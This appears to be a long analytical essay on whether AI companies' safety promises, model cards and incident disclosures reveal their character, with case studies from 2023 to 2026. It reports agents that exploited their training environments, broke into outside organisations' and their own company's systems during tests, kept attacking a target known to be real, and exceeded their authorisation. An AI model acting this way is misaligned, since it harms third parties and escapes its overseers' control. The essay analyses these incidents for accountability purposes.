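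- their own government, which might regulate them or take more drastic action;
- foreign governments, which might respond with military force;
- the public, which might take to the streets;
- their own employees, who might object.

This is Sobel's argument applied to a whole industry. A company gives up little by publishing an honest card about a harmless model, but it might lose its entire business by publishing one about a very dangerous model. Researchers can't resign over a result they never see, so the last item on the list matters most to anyone hoping that staff will keep a company honest.

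Even so, a company can publish a misleading card without lying. The forecaster thinks it very plausible that, if a company builds an AI that escapes human control, most of its employees will have sincerely believed, on flimsy evidence, that the AI wouldn't escape. A rushed team that badly wants to release a model may stop looking for problems once the results are good enough.

The rush and the secrecy would affect careful companies too. If every company's cards got worse together, readers would know less about the models but couldn't conclude that the companies had become less honest. They would have more reason to suspect a company whose cards got worse much faster than its rivals'.

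The forecaster concedes that cards could also improve. AI could make the testing more thorough by repeating experiments, checking which details of a test affect its result, and reading far more transcripts than people can. Because the cards will matter more, companies may put much more effort into them, and governments, rivals and independent experts will have more reason to read them closely. The forecaster expects other pressures to outweigh these improvements, but this is a judgement about incentives, with no measurements behind it. The arguments about secrecy and time seem stronger than the one about automation, which could easily make cards either better or worse.

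The proposed response is for outsiders to examine model cards much more closely. They would look for steps in the argument that don't follow, ask the people who designed a test what they make of its results, and press companies to show private evidence to a trusted third party. This would raise the chance of catching a lie, and changes in that chance moved the cutoff between 45 and 90 in the earlier example. It would also help companies whose staff have honestly fooled themselves.

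Close criticism can discourage disclosure if it falls only on companies that publish. A company that loses more to its critics than it gains in trust will stop publishing, just as it would if rivals learned too much from its cards. If critics do as much damage to companies that publish nothing, publishing can become the better choice again. The forecaster therefore argues that a shoddy card is better than none, and that critics should never treat a company more harshly for publishing a bad card than for publishing nothing. When a company admits to a mistake in training, critics should point out which of its rivals haven't said whether they made the same one.

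A shoddy card at least contains claims that someone can test, and a company that admits it was rushed has told readers something useful. But a shoddy card is better than none only for people who read it sceptically. A customer or official who takes the card's existence as proof that somebody has checked the model properly would have been safer without it.

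## What became of written promises when they grew expensive

AI companies have kept some of their written safety promises, stretched others and openly dropped a few. The broadest count covers eight voluntary commitments that the White House obtained from them. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed in July 2023, eight more signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

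### Counting kept promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. The commitment to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft became three questions, about cybersecurity, detecting disloyal insiders and limiting which staff can reach the weights. Two of the researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each of the 16 companies, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if the researchers found enough public evidence that it had done what it promised.

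The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). These six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and no other company scored above 60%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

Scores varied even more between promises. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which also advertises the models. They averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated sound and images, but many passed only because they don't make models that produce either. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. The lowest average was 17%, for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only 17% fits the company scores it lists. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an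 arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

The scores don't establish that companies keep inexpensive promises and neglect expensive ones, because they count only the actions that companies document publicly. Security against theft is expensive, but a sensible company may also not want to describe it in public. If two companies each keep 20 of their 30 promises, but one documents all 20 and the other documents only 10, they score 67% and 33%.

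The scores therefore partly measure disclosure. Seven of the 30 questions ask only whether a company reports something publicly, and a company can raise its score on the others by publishing more. A correlation between thorough model cards and high scores would be partly due to this overlap. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept promises without publishing any evidence, since only one of the eight commitments required public reporting.

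They also gave credit for a good step even if the company did something else to undermine it. Meta got its point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child exploitation. OpenAI got its point for advancing safety research, although in 2024 it had disbanded a safety team to which it had promised a fifth of its computing power.

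Even a perfect count of this kind would be weak evidence of how companies act when the stakes are high, because most of these promises never required a company to give up something it badly wanted, though a few other promises did.

### The chatbot that Anthropic held back

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, but didn't release it until March 2023. The company said it hadn't wanted to set off a race. The delay hurt Anthropic commercially, since ChatGPT became the product most people associated with AI. CSET treated the delay as a costly signal.

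Anthropic never promised in writing to hold back again. In March 2023 it wrote that it didn't want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and gave this as a reason for not publishing some of its research. Many outsiders inferred from its general attitude that it would keep its models slightly behind the most advanced ones on the market. A year later it released Claude 3 Opus, which it said beat OpenAI's GPT-4 on most of the usual benchmarks.

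By late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive was arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leading company can do more to pull its competitors towards better safety practices, though he admitted that being ahead also speeds up the field (Amodei, 2026).

Anthropic therefore broke no written promise by releasing leading models. But an observer who saw the delay in 2023 and expected Anthropic to keep holding back would have been wrong within a year, even though the delay had been a far greater sacrifice than publishing a model card. Holding back had also become less useful, because in 2022 Anthropic could hope to avoid starting a race, and by 2024 the race was well under way. The delay may still have been good evidence that Anthropic's leaders cared about safety, but it was a poor guide to what they would think safety required once they had rivals to keep up with, customers to serve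 and investors to repay.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of the company, and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out within four years how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI said it would give this work 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", meaning the computing power it had already arranged to use.

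The promise leaves a lot open, though it sounds large and precise. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by that day, and so owed the team 20. If it could spread them over the four years, it owed 5 a year. Once its yearly supply had grown to 500, those 5 would be 1% of the total, while someone who remembered only "20% for safety" would have expected 100.

Computing power was scarce, and OpenAI also needed it for its products. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to the 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests. OpenAI published no figures showing how much the team received.

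If Fortune's sources are right, it would be a weak defence for OpenAI to argue that the four years weren't over and that other teams carried on the work, because a disbanded team can't use its share of compute later. Competition is also a poor excuse, because OpenAI could have kept this promise whatever its rivals did, and keeping it wouldn't have made anyone less safe.

This case looks more like bad faith than any other here, but it may not have begun that way. Sutskever, the team's most senior advocate, was among the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, four months after the announcement, and he soon lost most of his influence as a result. The people who made the promise may have meant it, while those who controlled the computing power a few months later had other priorities. The result for an outsider who relied on the promise was the same as if it had been made in bad faith.

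### New security rules eight days before a launch

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy calls for stronger protections as its models' abilities become more dangerous. In May 2025 the company was preparing to release Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it would apply a set of protections called ASL-3. These are meant to prevent misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights.

On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic changed a footnote about model theft. According to its public log of revisions (2026), the security standard had previously made an explicit exception only for "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a skilled employee working for a foreign government. The new version extended the exception to all sophisticated insiders, so Anthropic no longer had to be able to stop a highly capable employee acting alone from stealing the model.

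Anthropic said the change made little difference to the danger. Its main worry about Opus 4 was that many people might get help with weapons from a model without safeguards. It argued that this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeats the safeguards for everyone than through a theft, and that only a few employees could have carried out a theft anyway. The argument is reasonable, but if a thief passed on copies of the model, everyone who received one could also use it without safeguards.

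Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he says people disagreed about what the old standard meant. Some thought it required Anthropic to stop even skilled employees with authorised access to the weights, which he considers unrealistic in the time the company had. Others thought it required much less. If the stricter reading was right, Anthropic would probably have had to delay Opus 4 or break its own rule.

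Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had also dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level of danger by the time it developed models at the level below. It said dangerous abilities don't emerge in neat levels, so it would review all its thresholds whenever it strengthened its protections.

Both changes could be sensible corrections, but an opportunistic company would have made the security change at the same time and could have given the same reasons. If Anthropic had published its argument about insiders six months earlier, outsiders could have judged it when no launch was pending. To its credit, Anthropic announces and dates its revisions, which is how outsiders know about the change.

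### Permission to follow a careless rival

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework to say that it might relax its own requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective than the other developer's.

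METR's original 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky quotes, suggested the idea before OpenAI adopted its clause. Companies would leave themselves a way out if careful developers would otherwise slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. But METR wanted any company using this exception to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. Under its clause, OpenAI would have to conclude nearly the opposite, that relaxing its rules did little harm, which a company's managers would find much easier to say.

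OpenAI broke no promise by adding the clause. It told people in advance what it might do under pressure, which makes the rest of the framework easier to believe. But it also let the least careful company in the industry influence everyone else's standards. If OpenAI's safeguards scored 10 and a rival released a dangerous model whose safeguards scored 3, OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. The clause is useful mainly for forecasting what OpenAI will do, and is less reassuring about how safe its models will be.

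### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's most famous promise was to pause training if it couldn't make its models safe enough. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models become too capable for the safety measures in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

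Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped that promise. It separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what the company thinks the whole industry should do. The industry-wide part lists much stricter protections, but Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Some of the coverage made the change sound more complete than it was. Anthropic still promises to delay development and release in two situations, both of which concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could greatly speed up AI research itself:

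- Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

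The hypothetical company with a dangerous model has a rival ahead of it, and nothing suggests that the rival is careful. Neither of Anthropic's promises would apply in that situation. They now cover the situations in which Anthropic would lose the least by waiting, because it would either be far ahead or have competitors that were also taking care.

Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on what all developers do. If it paused while others carried on, it said, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on leading models. This is the problem of time inconsistency. Anthropic added that the situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for, so it withdrew the promise before anyone could see whether it would have kept it.

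Karnofsky, who led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year, emphasises other problems. The old policy was widely understood to require protection against government-backed thieves once models reached certain abilities, and Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would reach them within two years. He saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing, potentially for years, or restricting the models so much that the effect would be similar.

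Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have persuaded anyone else to stop. Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after work that included a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects a long period in which a company can't show that the risk is either low or high. He thinks that if Anthropic paused during that period, it would look deluded, and its competitors would find it easier to raise money and hire people.

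Karnofsky's most important point is that the old policy put pressure on honesty inside the company. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have obliged it to slow down or stop, at great cost. He says there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities or that the protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgements as a result, but he felt the pressure.

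This complicates the use of model cards as evidence. A strict promise about how a company will respond to bad safety results makes its disclosures less trustworthy, because reporting those results honestly triggers a penalty. Anthropic removed some of the temptation to misreport when it dropped its promise, and at the same time it promised to publish more. It will issue a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, covering some models that it uses only internally. It will also publish a list of safety goals and grade itself against them.

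Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments. Some have concluded that AI companies' safety promises are worthless, and many now expect Anthropic to make an effort on safety only where it doesn't much interfere with business. Karnofsky replies that the policy always allowed for revision, including when other developers weren't making similar commitments. But he admits that people could easily get the impression that the policy was a binding promise, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

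That admission matters because the impression that Anthropic would stop if it had to helped the company attract staff and goodwill for more than two years. METR had already described the problem of careless rivals in 2023, so the objection to pausing alone wasn't new. Anthropic benefited from the promise while it was easy to keep and withdrew it when it began to look hard to keep, as an opportunistic company would. A careful company that had overpromised might do the same, but it would have less reason to complain when people trusted it less afterwards.

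The claim that nobody could keep this promise alone also needs qualifying, because Karnofsky describes a way to keep it: pausing. He means that pausing would have required an enormous sacrifice and that he thinks the result would have been worse for safety. He may well be right, but the promise existed for that kind of situation.

Another possible motive is California's SB 53, which gave Anthropic a reason to promise less because it fines companies that break their own safety frameworks. The law came into force eight weeks before version 3.0. But the dates don't support it well as the main explanation, because Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the law. Anthropic also says it uses separate documents to handle legal requirements that differ from its policy.

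### What Anthropic changed next

Anthropic has revised the policy several more times. Version 3.1, in April 2026, added a reminder that the company remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. Later that month, version 3.2 gave more power over outside reviews to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to look after the public interest in how Anthropic is run. The trust can now request a review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers.

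Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July and the latest in METR's list, requires the company to share completely unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees. Anthropic had previously promised them to all staff with regular clearance. It explained that some information had become too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. It also promised to disclose when it removes something from the public version of a report.

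The July revision made a less noticeable change to the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic decided that the threshold isn't crossed if AI tools make research much faster but the overall pace stays the same because progress would otherwise be slowing for unrelated reasons. It reasons that the threshold is meant to catch a dramatic acceleration, which it admits it has found hard to define. But the same threshold determines which models are "highly capable", and therefore when the remaining promises to delay apply, so small changes to its definition can loosen those promises without changing their wording.

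Anthropic has kept some of its new commitments. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), by 6 October it had built an automated system for finding ways around its safeguards against biological and chemical weapons, almost three months before its deadline. The system was meant to match the combined findings of everyone in Anthropic's reward programme for outsiders, a goal that Anthropic set and judged itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revised goals that month included a policy framework on how fast AI development should go. Goals like these are easier to keep than the old pledge, partly because Karnofsky wanted them to be ambitious but achievable.

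### Whether such promises ever bound anyone

Shah told 80,000 Hours in December 2025, twelve weeks before version 3.0, that a company that wants to get out of a published commitment "totally will just be able to do that". He gave Anthropic as an example, and said the first version of its policy was full of the word "commit" but later versions replaced much of this with weaker language. He thought the strong language had been a mistake and the change was good because it made Anthropic more effective, including at safety.

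He also thinks binding promises would be unwise even if they worked, because experts change their minds. Two or three years earlier, many researchers wanted to train models on more writing about AI safety so that the models could help with safety research. Many now want to filter it out, because a model could learn from it how a malicious AI behaves or which protections its developers plan to use. A company that had bound itself to the old advice would now be making its models less safe.

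That is a good argument against promising to use a particular method, but a weaker one against promising a result, such as not releasing a model until outsiders have checked it. Wiblin suggested promises of roughly this kind, including access for qualified auditors. Shah was more sympathetic to these, though he still thought they could backfire and wouldn't stop a company that wanted to get out of them. Wiblin also pointed out that outsiders ask for specific promises because they can't easily campaign for a company to "do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be".

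Version 3.0 supports Shah's view that a determined company can escape its promises, but Karnofsky's account suggests that the promises had real effects before then. He believes the policy made Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse much harder to defeat. Researchers gave priority to the filters that block dangerous requests, and teams across the company had to fit them into products, handle customer complaints and keep partners to the same rules. They did this because everyone knew the company had publicly set itself the goal. He isn't sure it was worth all the effort, but his account is evidence that a promise can change what a company does even if the company could abandon it.

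The difference seems to be the size of the sacrifice. Anthropic kept the promise about misuse, which took a lot of work and annoyed some customers. The pledge to pause might have required it to stop for years. Karnofsky himself doesn't believe that any leading AI company will unilaterally slow down by much because of a policy like this. If he is right, written promises can predict conduct reasonably well up to some level of sacrifice and hardly at all beyond it.

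Critics called Google's first safety framework weak and unambitious, and Shah says it never used the word "commit". He thinks it gave the public a better idea of what Google would do, so he finds Google's statements easier to trust.

Cautious wording probably does make a statement more accurate, but a company can also keep its word by promising almost nothing, for example by never pledging to pause. Google's record isn't spotless either, given the dispute over the late Gemini 2.5 Pro card. The cases here all come from Anthropic and OpenAI partly because those two companies made promises specific enough for outsiders to notice when the promises changed. A company's caution helps people predict its behaviour only if it says what it will do in the hard cases, as OpenAI's clause about rivals at least begins to do.

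### Why both sides cite Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a great deal about its models and its mistakes. In October 2024 it reported several failures to follow its own policy that few outsiders would have noticed. These included a set of tests it finished three days late and others that hadn't used basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It also announced publicly that it was withdrawing its best-known promise, and explained the decision at length.

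People who trust voluntary disclosure can point out that Anthropic told the public about an unpopular decision before any model made this necessary. Karnofsky argues that waiting until the last moment would have been worse, because other companies would have learned that they could scrap a promise as soon as it became inconvenient. Sceptics can answer that one of the most open companies in the industry still gave up its most important promise under pressure, and that if extensive disclosure couldn't predict that, there is little reason to rely on it elsewhere.

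The two sides disagree mainly about what a careful company would have done. Suppose an observer initially sees a 50% chance that Anthropic is careful and thinks 90% of opportunistic companies would have withdrawn the pledge. If 70% of careful companies would also have withdrawn it, because pausing alone would be futile, the withdrawal lowers the probability that Anthropic is careful only to 44%. If just 20% would have, the probability falls to 18%. Observers can't determine from Version 3.0 which assumption about careful companies is right, so those who already trusted Anthropic's reasoning can go on trusting it, while those who didn't can feel vindicated.

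Anthropic's later conduct hasn't resolved this. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission, and also that pausing AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company paused general releases of new advanced models in November 2026. Amodei says no particular safety problem forced it to. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose on the news, so it is hard to say how much the decision cost. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts it in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has little choice.

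## How companies acted in the incidents and release decisions of 2026

The events of 2026 provide a rough test of the forecast that more open companies will act better under pressure. Between July and September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Some of these companies also stopped training or held back models that year. Two groups had graded the companies' openness in late 2025, so readers can base the forecast on grades that predate the events and compare it with what each company did.

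### The grades in late 2025

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on how much they disclose, ranked five of the best-known companies in this order: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Anthropic disclosed almost everything that OpenAI did, and more. Meta's score had halved in a year, and xAI scored 14 out of 100, tied for last among all 13 companies. All of the five except xAI finished near the middle, and *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* suggests that large companies want to avoid a very low score but see little reward for a very high one.

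The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, had eight experts grade eight companies in six areas for its *AI Safety Index* (2025), using evidence up to 8 November 2025. The index covers more than disclosure, and information sharing is the area closest to what Wiblin's observers look at. The overall scores below run from 0 to 4.

| Company | Order in the Transparency Index | Information sharing, Safety Index | Overall, Safety Index |
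|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | A− | C+ (2.67) |
| Google | 2 | C | C (2.08) |
| OpenAI | 3 | B | C+ (2.31) |
| Meta | 4 | D− | D (1.10) |
| xAI | 5 | C | D (1.17) |

The information-sharing grade covers whether a company reports serious incidents to governments, whether it answered the institute's survey, which positions it took on safety laws, and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute about policy, which has little to do with candour.

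Both groups rank Anthropic first and place Google and OpenAI above Meta. They disagree about whether Google or OpenAI is more open and whether Meta or xAI comes last.

The grades were also becoming outdated by the summer. Stanford CRFM had scored Meta on Llama 4, which Meta then replaced with a new family of models called Muse. Meta's safety report for the first Muse model, Muse Spark, runs to more than 150 pages, which seems inconsistent with a D−. The institute's next edition, in July 2026, moved Meta from sixth to fourth and xAI from fourth to seventh, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). But most of the break-ins had already happened by July, so the 2025 grades are the better test.

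### How long the companies took to tell anyone

The disclosure lag is the time from when a company learns of a safety incident to when it tells the public or the authorities. The table shows the lag to the public, since several companies haven't said when they told the authorities.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company learned | When it told those affected | How the public learned of the company's role | Lag to the public |
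|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July | 20 July | 20 July | OpenAI announced it on 21 July | 1 day |
| OpenAI and Australia's Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | The Australian government announced it on 24 September | At least 43 days |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | Anthropic announced it on 30 July | About a week |
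| Meta and one company | No date given | Probably late July | No date given | Meta confirmed a press report on 5 August | Probably about a week |
| Google and three companies | May | End of July | No date given | Google confirmed a press report on 18 September | About 7 weeks |

OpenAI had little choice about disclosing quickly, so its one-day lag is less impressive than it looks. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, had announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that it had also reported the attack to law enforcement, without knowing who was responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face that day to ask whether the attack affected OpenAI. Four days later it asked for help with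 stolen credentials and found out that its own agents were the attackers. OpenAI could not have stayed silent after that without deceiving a victim that had already reported a crime.

The lag also depends on when OpenAI is judged to have learned of the problem. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier signs in that report. In late May, an internal team saw agents accessing the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided the test could continue. The public learned of that alert 60 days later. OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

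The first announcement by OpenAI (2026), which the company called preliminary, included little of this. Other AI executives demanded a fuller account, and Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had avoided journalists' questions about it. OpenAI promised a technical report and delivered one 36 days after the announcement. It also arranged for METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to publish their own findings.

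In the technical report, OpenAI disclosed not only the missed warnings but also that its agents had broken into the company's internal systems, and that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their surroundings. Outsiders would probably never have discovered how it had rewarded its models, so this admission is better evidence of candour than the one-day lag. It is still weaker evidence than it would have been without legal pressure. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI that same week and other states had told it to keep its documents, so leaving things out would have been risky.

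OpenAI had far more freedom in the Australian case. An agent it had asked to research medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The Australian government didn't notice the break-in. OpenAI discovered it while reviewing billions of agent runs, and *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August.

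OpenAI then waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia. It emailed an address that takes security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency looked at the email for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complaining that it "took until September 10 before there was any notification at all". OpenAI said it spent the time "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

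OpenAI's handling of the breach gives both its defenders and its critics a reasonable argument. Defenders can say that it looked for a problem nobody else knew about, found one, and reported it to the victim, when an opportunistic company with a good chance of never being found out would have been tempted to say nothing. Critics can respond that a company in regular contact with governments knew better ways to reach one than a tip line. It's also unclear whether OpenAI would have told the public, because the Australian government did so first. Emails the government released in November show its staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready, and OpenAI had disclosed six other cases of misbehaving agents the week before.

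That summer, OpenAI took a day to disclose an incident that the victim was already discussing in public, and at least six weeks to disclose one that only OpenAI knew about. Sobel's model would predict this pattern for an opportunistic company, though the difference in size between the incidents could also explain it. At Hugging Face, the agents had run their own code on 41 servers and taken four private code repositories, and both companies were still repairing the damage.

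### Three companies with the same contractor

Anthropic, Meta and Google make a better comparison because their incidents had a common origin. All three had hired Irregular, an Israeli firm that tests how well models can hack. In each case, the model was supposed to attack fictional companies in a sealed environment, but the environment was accidentally connected to the real internet. All three companies knew by about the end of July.

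Anthropic was the first to review its old tests. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement two days earlier, and stopped all its hacking tests the same day. The next day, after searching 141,006 test runs, it identified three incidents. On 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three organisations, but could reach only two, neither of which had noticed anything. Anthropic published its account on 30 July.

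Anthropic disclosed the incidents without being forced to by a journalist or victim, and it included details that made its models look worse. One model kept attacking a company after recognising that the company was real, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data. Another published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems.

Anthropic was less impartial when it interpreted these facts. It described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's values, listed how they differed from OpenAI's, and expressed "cautious optimism". But it warned that three cases weren't enough to show that newer models behave better. Readers can reject this interpretation and still use the facts, which Meta and Google did not make possible.

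ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) adds that Anthropic later reported a fourth incident, after a researcher resigned over safety concerns. The number of incidents Anthropic gave in July was therefore not final, though the order of events doesn't prove that the resignation prompted the disclosure.

Irregular told the other companies about the problem in late July. On 5 August, Mann reported in The Information (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*) that, according to people familiar with the matter, Meta's model had made changes inside the company it broke into. Meta then confirmed the incident to Fortune (2026) and others, but NPR (2026) reported that it wouldn't give more details about what the model had done.

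Two days later Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester sent Meta a long list of questions (Blunt Rochester, 2026). She asked for a time-stamped account of when Meta detected the incident and when it told the victim. She also asked whether Meta had notified any federal agency and whether there had been earlier incidents. Anthropic had included most of the equivalent dates in its first announcement.

Google stayed silent the longest. It learned from Irregular at the end of July that Gemini had broken into three companies, but confirmed this only after the Wall Street Journal reported it in September. By then OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all admitted to incidents, so Google must have known that people were interested. Google told the Guardian that it hadn't needed to inform the public because the model did no damage (*Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies*, The Irish Times, 2026,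 republished from the Guardian). Google also said that in all three cases the model stopped when it identified the company as real.

Google made sure that the three companies knew, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Google also notified the authorities. Shah's list of conduct that matters includes reporting to governments and other suitable bodies but does not include press releases. By that standard Google may have behaved well, and its incidents sound milder than Anthropic's. But outsiders had only Google's own account of how mild they were, and it came seven weeks late, while several governments were trying to work out how common such incidents had become.

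Of these three companies, the one with the best grades spoke first and gave the most detail. The grades don't explain the difference between the other two, Meta and Google. Both waited until reporters had the story. Meta had much worse grades but confirmed its incident six weeks sooner, mainly because a reporter found out sooner.

Judging companies by the lag between discovery and disclosure can also favor those that don't look for problems. Suppose two companies each have a break-in on 1 June. The first has good monitoring, discovers the break-in on 2 June, and tells the public 30 days later. The second discovers its break-in by accident on 1 September and tells the public the next day. The second company has the shorter lag, even though the first company's customers found out two months earlier. All the companies in the table took weeks or months to notice what their models had done, and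 Google and probably Meta found out from a contractor.

### Models held back and training stopped

Admitting to a break-in is embarrassing, but a company that holds back a finished model gives up sales to rivals. The hypothetical company with a dangerous model faces a decision more like the second.

In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview and said it would release it only to a small group of trusted organisations because the model was so "strikingly capable" at hacking. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among them. The restricted release was meant to let defenders find weaknesses in their software before attackers did.

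Nobody outside Anthropic can say exactly what this cost, but a rough calculation gives the scale. Suppose a company earns $40 billion a year and a new model would raise that by 10%. Each week of delay then costs about $77 million, two weeks about $150 million, and three months about $1 billion. The true figure could be higher, because customers who leave for a rival may not return. It could also be lower, because Anthropic's chosen partners were some of the largest customers a software company can have, and announcing that a model is too powerful to sell is very effective advertising for it.

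Outsiders can partly check how much Anthropic stood to lose in its dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 the US defence department wanted Anthropic to allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, which put at risk a contract worth up to $200 million. The department then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which also threatened its business with defence contractors, and Anthropic went to court. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within days and said the agreement contained similar limits.

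Anthropic knew roughly what would happen if it refused, because the department had threatened it in advance. It still refused, in the same week that it withdrew its pledge to pause. Taken separately, the two decisions suggest opposite conclusions about whether Anthropic keeps a promise when doing so would hurt the company. The restrictions concerned what customers do with a model, while the pledge concerned whether to build one, and a company's leaders can care much more about one than the other. The refusal also did not make Anthropic lose its place among the leading developers, which it feared would happen if it paused alone.

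After its test breaches, Anthropic suspended the hacking tests and temporarily halted some of its training, according to the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026). The November pause on new releases followed, and investors seemed to welcome it.

OpenAI stopped work several times, nearly always after something had gone wrong. In its July announcement, it said it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity". In August it paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed the release of its next model, Astra, which began reaching customers in early September. In late September, after another incident, it announced a broader pause covering its most capable models. The Wall Street Journal then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model didn't reliably stay within what it was authorised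 to do.

On the assumptions above, shelving a model weeks before its release would cost OpenAI at least tens of millions of dollars a week. But business customers don't want an agent that exceeds its authority, and after the summer OpenAI had good reason to expect subpoenas if one did. A company that cared only about profit might therefore have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra too. The same is true of the August pause, because OpenAI had just learned that its agents could get into its own systems. Of all these decisions, the restricted release of Mythos and the refusal to the Pentagon are the best evidence of character, because Anthropic made them before any accident forced it to.

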